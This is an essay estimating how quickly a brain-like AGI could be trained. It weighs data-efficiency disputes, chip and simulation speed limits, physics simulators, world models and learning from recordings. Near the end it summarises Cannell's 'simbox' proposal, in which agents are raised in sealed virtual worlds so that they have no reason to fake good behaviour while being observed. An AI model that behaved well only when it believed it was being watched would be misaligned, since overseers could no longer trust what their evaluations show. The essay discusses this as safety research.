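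A child also sees what people are talking about. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking hours. The network learned to match video frames with what adults were saying at the time. Given a word and four pictures from the child's world, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It had no built-in knowledge of objects or of other people's intentions. But the test covered only 22 words, nearly all for visible things, and a two-year-old can do much more with words than pick out pictures.

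### Cotra's much larger estimate

Cotra's neural-network hypotheses imply that a machine would need far more experience than a child, because they assume it would learn like the deep networks of 2020. The amount of data those networks needed grew almost in proportion to their number of parameters (the values adjusted during training).

Cotra also considered how much experience goes into each data point. A language model can check its prediction against the very next word, but a system learning to run a company might wait months to find out whether a decision was good. She called this the effective horizon length, meaning the subjective time a learner needs, on average, to tell whether a small change to itself has improved its performance. The total is then:

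**subjective time = number of data points × effective horizon length**

Suppose a network has 10¹⁴ parameters, about one for each connection in the brain, and needs one data point for every ten parameters. It would then need 10¹³ data points. These are round numbers for illustration, not Cotra's.

| Effective horizon length | Subjective time needed | Multiple of a person's waking time to age 20 |
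|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 317,000 years | 24,000 |
| 1 minute | 19 million years | 1.4 million |
| 1 hour | 1.1 billion years | 86 million |

Cotra didn't expect one learner to go through all this in sequence, since developers can process many data points at once. She was very unsure of the right horizon and considered values from about a second to many years.

A brain doesn't follow this rule. By age 20 it has had about 4.2 × 10⁸ waking seconds, or one for every 240,000 connections, and the genome holds far too little information to make up the difference. This may be partly because the brain doesn't depend on delayed rewards alone. A learner that constantly predicts what it will see and hear next gets feedback many times a second, even if it must wait much longer to find out whether a decision was wise. So Cotra's estimate is a reasonable warning about scaling up the networks she studied,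 but a poor guide to how much experience a machine that learns as the brain does would need.

### The 2026 dispute

An online essay in June 2026 argued that most of the gap between people and deep learning comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent 16 years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. A self-driving system usually starts without any of that, and has to run on a small computer in the car. The essay also points out that the brain has many more connections than the largest AI models are thought to have parameters, and that larger models generally need less data. AI companies have also had little reason to use less text. Training on the same text four times works almost as well as training on four times as much text, but new text has usually been cheaper.

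Patel thinks the gap between how much data people and AI models need is real and enormous. He calculates that a person taking in 2,000 words an hour gets about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He accepts that a fair comparison with a teenager learning to drive should include the teenager's 16 years of experience, but says self-driving companies have still needed 1,000 to 10,000 times more data.

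He also argues that a larger network could not close the gap. In 2022 DeepMind researchers fitted a formula to the performance of language models, known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

**L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ**

DeepMind's scaling law is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the model's prediction error, N is its number of parameters, D is its amount of training data, E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. When developers divide their computing budget between N and D to minimize L, the parameter term, A/N^α, is β/α times the data term, B/D^β. An infinitely large network would have no parameter term, so its data term could grow to equal the original sum of both terms without raising L. This would reduce the data requirement by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β), which is about 8.5 with DeepMind's values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, and about 7 with a later correction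 to the constants.

If this formula holds, size explains less than a factor of ten of a gap that is at least 50,000-fold. But the formula describes one family of networks trained on text, and a different kind of learner might gain more from being large. Patel himself concludes that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

His other main point is that the gap persists after training. A model that has read much of the internet has plenty of prior knowledge, yet companies still pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill. During training, a model may attempt the same problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would attempt it once or twice. The essay answers that such models can also learn an unfamiliar notation from one example in their instructions. Both observations are correct, but learning a notation for the length of a conversation is much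 easier than acquiring a lasting professional skill.

Byrnes agrees that comparing a teenager's driving lessons with a company's entire dataset is unfair. But he says no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he argues, companies would have used it instead of doing something much harder. The essay's author replied that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, given about two years of varied driving, had perhaps a 60% chance of matching a human driver, but nobody has tested this guess.

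They also disagree about how much sensory data matters. The essay estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a leading model's training text contains. Byrnes and Patel both respond by pointing to people born blind, who lack more than 99% of the usual data by Byrnes's estimate. But a blind child still handles objects and hears people talk about them, which the text-only BabyLM models never do, so a small amount of the right sensory experience may matter a lot.

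The disagreement about imagined practice bears most directly on training time. The essay cites EfficientZero and similar programs as evidence that a machine can learn from little experience if it practices inside its own model of the world. Byrnes says that if AlphaZero, which played about 40 million games against itself, had simulated all but 100 of them internally, he would still count all 40 million as experience. People mostly stop attending to their surroundings when they replay a memory or play chess in their heads, so he thinks imagined practice replaces sensory experience rather than adding to it.

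Byrnes's way of counting is better for estimating training time. Imagined practice can reduce W, but it still takes computing time, and the essay's author accepts that most gains in sample efficiency will require more computing. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) used a single model for all 26 Atari games and reached 110% of the human score, but training took about 3.5 hours per game on consumer graphics cards. The play would have lasted 1.85 hours, so the model learned at roughly half the speed of real time.

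## How much faster than a brain the learner could run

To fit 36,000 to 117,000 hours of experience into a two-week run (336 hours), a learner would have to run about 107 to 348 times as fast as a person, even if none of the experience depended on the real world. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes assumes a speed-up of 100 or more from a mix of faster thinking, parallel copies and the removal of human inefficiencies. Of these, only faster thinking clearly raises k.

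### Why fast transistors are not enough

A neuron usually fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a transistor can switch in a nanosecond or less. Byrnes estimates that silicon chips are about ten million times faster than brains. But a large chip has about 100 billion transistors, the brain has about 100 trillion connections, and it takes many transistors to do the work of one connection. The chip therefore has to reuse the same circuits for different parts of the network, which uses up most of its speed advantage.

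Nvidia's H100, a chip for training AI, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is also Cotra's central estimate of the brain's computing rate. If her estimate is right, one H100 at full speed would run one brain-like learner at k = 1, without the ten-million-fold advantage.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expects a skilled builder to find methods that need fewer operations in total, because a chip can do a billion operations one after another in a second and a brain can do only about 100. The engineer Jacob Cannell replies in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that a processor doing one thing at a time wastes nearly all of its circuitry, and that modern chips get their power from doing many things at once. Both have a point. Byrnes thinks the whole cerebellum, which has half the brain's neurons, is largely a workaround for slow nerve signals, and a machine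 with fast signals might not need it. But nobody knows how much of the rest of the brain's work a programmer could shorten in this way.

Memory also limits speed, because a chip has to fetch stored values before it can calculate with them. Cannell estimates that a high-end graphics chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations per second but only about 10¹² memory operations. It reaches that calculation rate by using each fetched value many times, which works well for the dense grids of numbers in today's networks. He puts the brain at about 10¹⁴ operations per second, scattered across its connections. If each operation needed its own fetch, a single chip would run at a hundredth of human speed.

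In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes argues that a well-designed program would need far fewer fetches. He first guessed that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, then raised this to 100 gigabytes because of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized 9,000 books or more. Ten H100s can together read about 33 terabytes per second. At k = 100, they could read a 100-gigabyte store about three times per subjective second, or a 10-gigabyte store about 33 times. Byrnes thinks that would be plenty, since most of what a person knows is not in use at any given moment. However, if the machine needed a one-byte number for each of the brain's connections, it would have to store 100 terabytes, and ten H100s hold less than one terabyte.

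Buying more chips relieves both limits, but it doesn't shorten the delay each time one step has to wait for another. If a learner needs n steps in sequence per subjective second, and each takes t seconds of wall-clock time, then:

**k ≤ 1/(n × t)**

*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) shows how delays in sending messages and starting programs limit the speed of simulated neurons. The simulations it reviews typically update every neuron 10,000 times per second of brain time. To run 100 times faster than a brain (k = 100), the computer has to finish each update in a microsecond. A message between two machines takes about 5 microseconds on an older high-speed network and 0.5 on a modern one. Starting even a tiny program on a graphics chip takes at least 2.5 microseconds. One leading simulator starts four programs per update, which limits it to about k = 10 however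 fast the chip calculates.

A learner that didn't imitate individual neurons could take coarser steps. If it took 1,000 steps per subjective second and each took 10 microseconds to run, the limit would be k = 100. With 100 steps per subjective second, the limit would be k = 1,000. We can't say which figure is closer to the truth until somebody knows the algorithm.

### Two estimates from 2021

In 2021, Byrnes made a rough estimate of training speed. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar with about 10²³ FLOP in 14 days. The lifetime anchor is ten times that, so the same computers would need 140 days. Thirty subjective years in 140 days is about 80 subjective seconds per wall-clock second.

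The estimate comes from dividing one computing rate by another. AlphaStar's computers averaged about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, roughly 80 times Cotra's central figure for the brain. DeepMind reached that rate partly by having its agents play many games at once, so AlphaStar shows that a company could buy enough computing for k = 80, but not that one learner could use it all on a single stream of experience. Byrnes acknowledged that the comparison holds only if a brain-like algorithm can be spread across chips at least as well as AlphaStar was.

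He then checked his answer against traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how quickly a computer can follow links in a huge network. TEPS therefore tests communication more than arithmetic. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, had used it in 2015 to compare computers with the brain, which it rated at between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 64 × 10¹³ TEPS. By that comparison, the supercomputers of the time fell short of running a brain in real time by less than a factor of ten.

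Byrnes thought this was too pessimistic because the TEPS test links points at random, so on a large machine nearly every link runs from one chip to another. But most of the brain's connections are short. If 400 chips split a brain of a million cubic millimeters, each would cover a cube about 13.5 millimeters across, and most connections would stay within one chip. A long nerve fiber that branches only near its end would also need just one message between chips, however many neurons it reached. Byrnes calculated that traffic between chips would be about a thousand times lower than the TEPS figure implies.

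If he is right about the traffic, communication would allow speeds well above real time. But his correction reduces the number of messages, not the time each one takes, so a learner that must wait for a message between chips at every step still faces the limit of 1/(n × t).

### How fast brain simulations run

In 2014 researchers published a model of the neurons beneath a square millimeter of cortical surface, about 80,000 cells with 300 million connections. Simulating one second of activity took several minutes, and neuroscientists have since competed to speed it up. The table gives their results, collected by Senk and colleagues, as values of k.

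| Year | Hardware | k |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 conventional server computers | 0.4 |
| 2018 | One data-center graphics chip | 0.5 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, a brain-inspired machine with thousands of small processors | 1 |
| 2021 | One high-end desktop graphics card | 1.4 |
| 2021 | Two 128-core server computers | 1.9 |
| 2022 | 345 reprogrammable chips in an IBM research machine | 4 |
| 2023 | One gaming graphics card (RTX 4090) | 3.7 |
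| 2023 | 35 reprogrammable chips with a custom network | 20 |

The server result comes from Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*. One server reached k = 1.5, and adding a second, identical one raised the speed by only about a quarter. In one arrangement, the simulation suddenly slowed down when processor cores first had to share the same fast memory.

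Senk and colleagues doubt that conventional chips will get past k = 10 without much better algorithms, but they consider k = 100 plausible for specialized hardware. The current record is for a tiny network. The brain has over 300,000 times as many connections, so simulating it with the same number of connections per chip would take nearly 12 million of the chips that reached k = 20, assuming they didn't slow down. A larger model, which covers 32 visual areas of a macaque's brain, runs far slower than real time.

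These simulations also leave out learning. The model's connection strengths are fixed, and its overall activity hardly changes if every connection of the same type has the same strength. The IBM team didn't need to store the connections, because its program could regenerate them from random numbers. A learner would have to store its connections, because they hold what it has learned. Senk and colleagues expect simulations of this size to slow down once they include learning, and report that even the best simulators can't yet handle learning in larger models.

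Analog circuits, which imitate neurons physically instead of calculating what they do, can run much faster. BrainScaleS, a family of chips developed in Heidelberg, runs at 1,000 to 10,000 times the speed of biology. *Structural plasticity on an accelerated analog neuromorphic hardware system* (2019) attributes this to circuits whose natural electrical response is about 1,000 times quicker than a neuron's. Designers don't always want this speed. *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020) lists Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth as running in biological real time.

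BrainScaleS is fast, but it can run only small networks. A second-generation chip has 512 neurons and 131,072 connections, according to *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022). The first generation joined many chips on a silicon wafer, which holds up to 180,000 neurons but only 40 million connections, according to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019). One wafer has too few connections for the square-millimeter model, and matching the number in the whole brain would take 2.5 million wafers.

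Unlike the square-millimeter simulations, BrainScaleS was built to learn. Its designers write in *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) that the first generation could follow only one rather inflexible kind of learning rule. The second has small processors on the chip that can run any rule a programmer writes, but they are digital and don't share the analog circuits' speed-up. An early version of these processors ran at 100 million cycles per second, so with the neurons running 1,000 times faster than biology, each processor had only 100,000 cycles per subjective second to update all the connections it served.

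### What ten chips could do

Byrnes expects researchers to train a brain-like AGI on at least "ten H100s or whatever". At 40% of their peak speed, ten H100s deliver 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Dividing that by the rate needed to run the learner at human speed gives the highest k that this throughput allows. The table does this for several estimates of the total computation in a human upbringing, dividing each by the lifetime anchor's 10⁹ seconds to get the human-speed rate.

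| Estimate | Total FLOP | k on ten H100s | Length of run | H100s needed for two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannell, high end | 10²⁶ | 0.04 | 790 years | 207,000 |
| Cotra, central brain estimate | 10²⁴ | 4 | 8 years | 2,100 |
| Greenblatt | 3 × 10²³ | 13 | 2.4 years | 620 |
| Byrnes, upper bound | 10²³ | 40 | 9.5 months | 207 |
| Byrnes, a thousandth of GPT-4's training | 2 × 10²² | 200 | 2 months | 41 |
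| What ten H100s can do in two weeks | 5 × 10²¹ | 830 | 2 weeks | 10 |

Counting only waking hours makes the two-week claim easier to meet. Ten H100s could get through 117,000 hours of experience in two weeks if the learner needed no more than about 1.2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second to run at human speed. For 36,000 hours, the limit rises to 3.7 × 10¹³. The claim therefore holds only if the brain estimate is roughly 30 to 90 times lower than Cotra's, or about 200 times lower if the learner has to experience all 10⁹ seconds.

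Byrnes's 2023 post argues for a low estimate, starting from a report that Joe Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated that signals cross connections in the brain 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times per second, and allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each crossing. Byrnes thinks the top of the first range is too high, and that one FLOP per crossing is enough because much of what a neuron does with its inputs looks like simple logic. That leaves 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A two-week run on ten chips would be possible at the bottom of this range but not at the top.

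He then says he would feel comfortable dividing by perhaps another 100, because programmers who understood the algorithm could write it directly instead of simulating neurons. With that reduction, ten chips could finish in about three days even at the top of his range, if no other limit applied. But he says he is stating the factor "without justification".

He later added an example that makes it more believable. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to reproduce its behavior perfectly struggled to make his program keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, whereas looser imitations had played the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Skipping unnecessary detail can therefore reduce the processor speed needed by a factor of 100. But the people who wrote the looser versions could see whether the games still worked, and nobody yet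 knows which details of the brain a learner can do without.

Cannell reaches the opposite conclusion from a similar count of signals. He thinks the brain's 10¹⁴ operations per second could be equivalent to as much as 10¹⁶ FLOP per second on a graphics chip, because such chips handle scattered operations badly. He and Byrnes disagree more about how well the brain's work would suit the hardware than about how much work the brain does.

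In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP is "perhaps roughly" the computation in a human lifetime. He put the cost at about $200,000 in 2025. On his estimate, a two-week run would need around 620 H100s, which many companies could afford. Cotra's estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP would require about 2,100. High estimates of brain computation therefore cast much more doubt on whether a small group could do this on a handful of chips than on whether a rich company could do it in weeks. But the company would have to spread one learner's thinking over hundreds or thousands of chips, and the delays between them might keep the learner from running that fast.

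Greenblatt also expects the first working versions to be inefficient, needing perhaps 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime. A two-week run would then take about 620,000 H100s. Byrnes replies that nobody would wait a year for a run to finish when they could spend a few months speeding up the program first, and he expects most of this work to happen before the algorithm attracts much attention.

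Efforts to speed up simulations of a square millimeter of cortex suggest that the work could take longer than a few months. Between 2018 and 2023, several teams working on a fixed and fully published model raised the record about 37-fold, from k = 0.5 to k = 20. An AI company could put far more people and money into the job, but it would be speeding up a much larger program that also has to learn. In 2021 Byrnes himself guessed that turning a new brain-like algorithm from rough research code into polished software running on suitable chips would take three to six years.

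## Simulated worlds, recorded data and the real world

A learner that runs 100 times faster than a person needs a world that runs 100 times faster too. Any time it spends waiting for a real arm to move or a real person to answer counts toward W. Its developers could use physics simulators, worlds generated by a neural network, recorded video and text, and real people and robots.

### Physics simulators

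A physics simulator is a program that calculates how objects move, collide and slide. Robotics researchers rely on simulators partly because real robots are slow and fragile. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a legged robot that learns by trial and error can damage itself.

Older simulators ran on a computer's main processor while the robot's neural network ran on a graphics chip. Moving data between the two could take up to 50 times as long as the graphics chip's own work. Newer simulators such as Nvidia's Isaac Gym do the physics, scoring and training on the graphics chip, as *Booster Gym* (2025) explains. Graphics chips are good at applying one instruction to many sets of numbers at once, so they can simulate thousands of robots side by side.

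Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used Isaac Gym to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They ran 4,096 simulated copies on one chip, all controlled by one network. A copy that crossed its patch of ground moved to a harder one, and a copy that covered less than half the required distance moved back to an easier one. The network learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and on slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles in under 20 minutes. Comparable controllers had taken 82 to 120 hours to train.

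None of the copies ran on a fast clock, however. The researchers updated the network 1,500 times, and each copy took 24 steps of 0.02 seconds between updates:

**1,500 × 24 × 0.02 s = 720 s = 12 minutes**

Each copy lived through 12 minutes in a little under 20 minutes of wall-clock time, so k was only about 0.6. Together, the copies had 34 days of experience. Splitting experience among many copies suits walking, because it is soon clear whether a step went well. Rudin and colleagues found that learning suffered only when each copy ran for fewer than about 25 consecutive time steps, or half a second, between updates. A learner that needs one long, continuous run of experience couldn't benefit from the other 4,095 robots unless its copies could share what they learned.

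A brain-like AI would need a single simulation that runs fast, and the limit k ≤ 1/(n × t) applies to the simulated world as well as the learner. The simulator for the ANYmal robot took 200 steps per simulated second. To run 100 times faster than real time (k = 100), the computer would have 50 microseconds for each step, and just starting 20 tiny programs on a graphics chip would take that long. CPUs have shorter delays and can already simulate one simple robot much faster than real time. A furnished kitchen would be harder to simulate quickly, because simulators spend much of their time calculating which objects are touching. Rudin and colleagues saved time by checking for contact only at ANYmal's feet, shanks, knees and base.

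Simulators also differ from reality in ways that can make skills learned in them fail in the real world. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes a mechanical hand that learned to turn the faces of a cube entirely in simulation. Ordinary software chose which faces to turn, so the network controlling the hand only had to learn to handle the cube. A second network tracked the cube through cameras. When the researchers trained it on plain simulated images, it misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality.

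Their solution was domain randomization, which means varying the simulation so widely that the real world looks like one more variation. Once they varied the lighting, colors and camera positions, the error on real images fell to about 8 degrees. They also varied the physics, and by the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 meters per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth. Their program widened these ranges automatically as the hand improved.

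Training the hand on all this variation took about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months, using 64 training chips and 920 separate computers. In ten trials with a real cube, its best version completed at least half of a full scramble six times, and in two of those it completed the whole scramble. When the hand had to judge the angles of the faces from camera images instead of from sensors inside the cube, it never completed a full scramble.

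A brain-like learner might need less variation in simulation, because it would keep learning in the real world. OpenAI's robot hand could adapt a little after training. Its network's connection strengths were fixed by then, but the network had a short-term memory. In simulated tests, the hand flipped the cube about 1.6 seconds faster after some practice than on its first attempt.

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained controllers for two-legged robots in a quarter of an hour on one gaming graphics card. The controllers learned to cope with rough ground and repeated shoves. But the researchers explain that the first test on a real robot usually reveals an error in the simulator. Engineers then correct the simulator, retrain the controller and test it again, repeating the process until it is reliable. Fast simulation shortens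 each round, but the tests on the robot still take real time.

Simulators can teach balance and the handling of rigid objects, and a learner could probably get much of an infant's physical practice from them. They model cloth, food and liquids less accurately, and physics simulators contain no people to talk to.

### Worlds that a neural network generates

Programmers have to write a physics simulator's rules by hand. A world model is a neural network that learns such rules by predicting what comes next, and an agent can then practice inside its predictions.

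Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to play the video game Minecraft without letting it practice in the game itself. They first trained a network on recordings of people playing, so that it could predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. They then trained it to predict which actions players would take and which situations would earn a reward. Finally, the agent practiced by trial and error in sequences that the network generated.

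Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone. The task takes more than 20,000 actions in a row, and experienced human players need about 20 minutes to do it. Dreamer 4 succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. An earlier Dreamer had learned to find diamonds by playing the game, but it needed up to 100 million steps, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023).

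Dreamer 4 needed a record of the player's actions for only a small part of its training video, and it learned most of what it knew from video alone. That is encouraging for training a learner on ordinary web video, which shows what people did but not the commands their brains sent to their muscles.

Generated worlds are slow, though. Dreamer 4's world model runs in real time on a single graphics chip, and Google DeepMind's Genie 3 also keeps pace with a person. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes how the model builds a world from a written description and lets a user move through it at 24 frames per second. The model can't prepare frames in advance, because each one depends on what the user has just done. It also has to take account of earlier frames, so that a tree is still there when the user turns back.

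For a learner at k = 100, Genie 3 would have to produce 2,400 frames per second, or one about every 0.4 milliseconds. Buying more chips would let developers run more worlds at once, but speeding up one world a hundredfold is much harder. The learner might manage with fewer or rougher frames. Dreamer 4 practices on compressed descriptions of frames and doesn't need finished pictures, but a learner that has to discover how to see would probably need something closer to them.

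Genie 3's worlds stay largely consistent for only several minutes, and the model's visual memory goes back about one minute. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* also gives the limit as a few minutes of interaction rather than hours. Much of what a child learns, such as where things are kept and which people keep their promises, depends on waking up in the same house every morning. Genie 3 also has trouble with several independent characters in one scene, and it often can't produce readable text unless the user supplied the words.

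Hafner and colleagues add that models like Genie 3 still don't reliably simulate the precise physics of objects, and often need many graphics chips to run one scene. An agent that practices in such a world will learn the world's errors. It also can't learn facts there that were missing from the world model's training data, so a world model is best thought of as a way to get more out of recordings.

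### What a learner can get from recordings

A learner can go through recorded video and text as fast as it can take them in. At k = 100, a ten-hour lecture course would take six minutes. There is also plenty of material. In 2025 Meta trained a network called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, which is 9 to 28 times the waking experience a person uses to reach adulthood.

But a recording doesn't respond to anything the learner does, and Held and Hein's kittens show why that could matter. The kittens in the basket could walk around their unlit cages between sessions, but they had no chance to see how their own movements changed the view. A learner that only watches video is in much the same position.

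Human infants also learn poorly from recordings. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues had Mandarin speakers read to and play with nine-month-old American infants for about five hours, spread over 12 sessions. The infants learned to tell apart two Mandarin consonants that English doesn't distinguish. Infants who only watched recordings of the same speakers did not. Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff later found that two-year-olds didn't learn new verbs from a recording, but learned them equally well from someone in the room and from someone who responded to them over a video call.

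Older children and adults learn a great deal from books and films, so a learner may need people who respond to it mainly at the start. Infants may ignore recordings because they innately prefer people who respond to them. Programmers could weaken that preference in a machine, though they might lose something useful with it.

V-JEPA 2 suggests that recordings can supply some of what the basket kittens missed. After the million hours of video, Meta's researchers trained it on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings that included the arm's movements. The network could then plan by predicting which movements would bring the scene closer to a picture of the goal. It controlled arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, and picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts.

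The robot recordings were about one part in 16,000 of the total, and V-JEPA 2 never controlled a robot during training. It learned how actions change the world from recordings of someone else's actions. If a brain-like learner could do the same, it might need only days of real-world practice. But moving a cup across a table is a very small part of what an adult can do. Recordings also show only what the people who made them chose to try, whereas a child can test its own guesses. EMPA, the game-playing program, did much worse when it couldn't choose its own experiments.

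### Why some experience stays at the world's pace

The table shows how long some real-world events would seem to a learner at k = 100. The durations are illustrative.

| Event | Wall-clock time | Subjective time at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A person thinks and answers | 3 seconds | 5 minutes |
| A robot arm picks up a cup | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Two people have a short conversation | 10 minutes | 17 hours |
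| Bacteria grow overnight in a dish | 16 hours | 67 days |
| Tomato seedlings produce ripe fruit | 10 weeks | 19 years |
| A company finds out whether a product sells | 1 year | 100 years |

The learner could read while it waited, but the delay might still harm its learning. A baby who drops a spoon hears it hit the floor almost at once. If the sound came many minutes later, the baby might never connect it to the drop. Developers could slow the learner to human speed whenever it dealt with the real world, but it would learn nothing else in that time.

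Recorded cases could replace some of the experience that takes longest to gain. Medical students study patients whose illnesses ended long ago, and a learner could read the histories of thousands of companies in a day or two. But few people would put a new graduate in charge of a hospital, however many cases the graduate had read. Some of what experienced managers know comes from experiencing the results of their own decisions, and nobody has measured how much.

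Robots present a similar problem, because they have nothing close to the amount of data used to train a large language model. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train such a model. He argued that simulation works well for walking and acrobatics but less well for handling objects, and that it is hard to work out a robot's movements from video of people. Companies also pay operators to steer robots by hand, but eight hours of that work produces only eight hours of data. Goldberg proposed using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collecting data while they work.

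His estimate is a fair measure of the gap for training robots the way companies train LLMs, but a learner as efficient as a child would need far less data. A thousand robots working around the clock could record 117,000 hours in five days, although the learner would get a thousand separate stretches of about five days each instead of one continuous stretch of experience.

Language models might replace people as conversation partners. People speak about 150 words a minute, or a little over three tokens per second, so a model talking with a learner at k = 100 would have to produce roughly 330 tokens per second. In 2024 the chip company Cerebras reported almost 970 tokens per second from the largest version of Llama 3.1, so speed is not the main obstacle, at least for written conversation.

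It is harder to say whether a language model behaves enough like a person. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model then predicted each person's answers to a standard social survey, and was 85% as accurate as the people themselves were at reproducing their own answers two weeks later. But answering a survey doesn't involve noticing that a child is confused, losing patience with it or remembering what it did last month. A learner brought up by language models might also pick up their mistakes, and its developers would discover this only by introducing it to real people.

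The two-week estimate leaves little time for any of this. Even if the learner spent all 336 hours in the real world and everything else took no time, real-world experience could make up only 0.3% of a 117,000-hour childhood, or 0.9% of a 36,000-hour one. Two weeks is long enough for 62 hours with a robot but not for a school term with human teachers.

### Whether such a world would be enough

Byrnes wrote in 2021 that programmers would probably be able to train a brain-like AGI on videos, books and virtual environments, with a comparatively small amount of real-world practice at the end. He pointed out that people who have spent their lives in the real world quickly learn to get around in virtual reality.

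That example involves the easier direction of transfer, from the real world to a simplified one built for people who can already see and move. A learner going from simulation to the real world would meet friction, clutter and other people's moods, which its simulators may have left out. The robot results are more relevant, and they support his view much more for walking than for fine work with the hands.

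Byrnes argued that very bright, energetic people don't need to be forced through school, because they will teach themselves mathematics or engineering if they have a library or the internet. A reader replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that such people still grew up imitating adults and using things that others had made. The reader knew of several brilliant people with little schooling, but of none who had been feral children. On this view, even the correct algorithm would do nothing impressive in a poor environment.

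Byrnes agreed that somebody would have to build a suitable environment but said it would not be hard. As a minimal example, he suggested existing simulated worlds where the young AGI could move around and stack blocks, plus unrestricted two-way access to the internet, especially YouTube. He thought this would probably be enough to make the system capable, but not safe. He also cited the sign language that deaf children in Nicaragua created.

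The Nicaraguan case supports both sides, since the children invented their own grammar but needed one another to do it. Cases of feral children are weaker evidence than they seem, because the children lacked nearly everything at once. In 1970, social workers in Los Angeles found a 13-year-old girl whose father had kept her shut in a room for most of her life. She later learned many words but never normal grammar. Her father had also beaten and underfed her, so nobody can say how much of the damage came from the lack of conversation.

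A machine with internet access would not be feral in this sense, since it could see and read a great deal of what people have made. The beginning would be harder, because two-way access would be of little use before the machine could read, search or write to anyone. Until then it would have only the blocks and whatever videos appeared. Kuhl's findings with infants suggest that this could be a poor way to start learning a language.

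Byrnes would need to show that a learner raised this way adapts to a real body and real people within days. It would also have to manage with few replies from people, because every real conversation adds to W. His critic would need to identify something children get from other people that neither recordings nor language models can provide. One test would be to raise two identical learners on the same material and give only one a partner who responds. Nobody can run either test without the algorithm.

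In *LOVE in a Simbox Is All You Need* (2022), Cannell suggested raising groups of agents in sealed virtual worlds, where they would interact with one another but know nothing about computers or the society outside. His main purpose was safety. Agents who don't know that anyone is testing them have no reason to fake good behavior, so researchers could see how they treat one another before letting any of them out.

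The plan would also remove the wait for human replies, because everyone in the simulated world would run at the same speed. But it would take much more computing. On Greenblatt's estimate, a two-week childhood needs about 620 H100s for one learner, so a village of 100 would need 62,000, not counting the computing needed to run the world itself. The designers would also have to supply a language and a culture, or wait for the agents to develop them over several generations. And Cannell would have to show that agents who were kind in a virtual village stayed kind after learning that they were in a simulation.

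The seal also adds to the training time. The agents couldn't use the internet or modern books without learning about the outside world, so they would have to study modern science, technology and society after leaving. If catching up took five subjective years, it would add about 18 days at k = 100.

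## Learning that has to happen in order

Some lessons have to come in sequence because later ones depend on earlier ones. In Byrnes's example, a student has to learn multiplication before nonabelian cohomology, a topic in graduate-level mathematics. Others may have to come in sequence because of the learner's memory, which might need time to settle or might lose old lessons when new ones arrive. A machine would also have to learn multiplication first, but it might not need a sequence that exists only because of how human memory works.

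### The longest chain of lessons

Lessons depend on one another much as the jobs on a building site do, where the roof has to wait for the walls and the walls for the foundations. The longest chain of dependent lessons is the longest run in which each lesson requires the one before it. Suppose a course has 100 lessons of one hour each, and its longest chain has 20. If n learners divide the course between them and can pool what they know instantly, then:

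**time needed ≥ the larger of 100/n hours and 20 hours**

One learner needs 100 hours, two need at least 50, and five need at least 20. A thousand learners also need at least 20, so sharing can shorten the course at most fivefold. Whether learners could pool their knowledge like this is a separate question.

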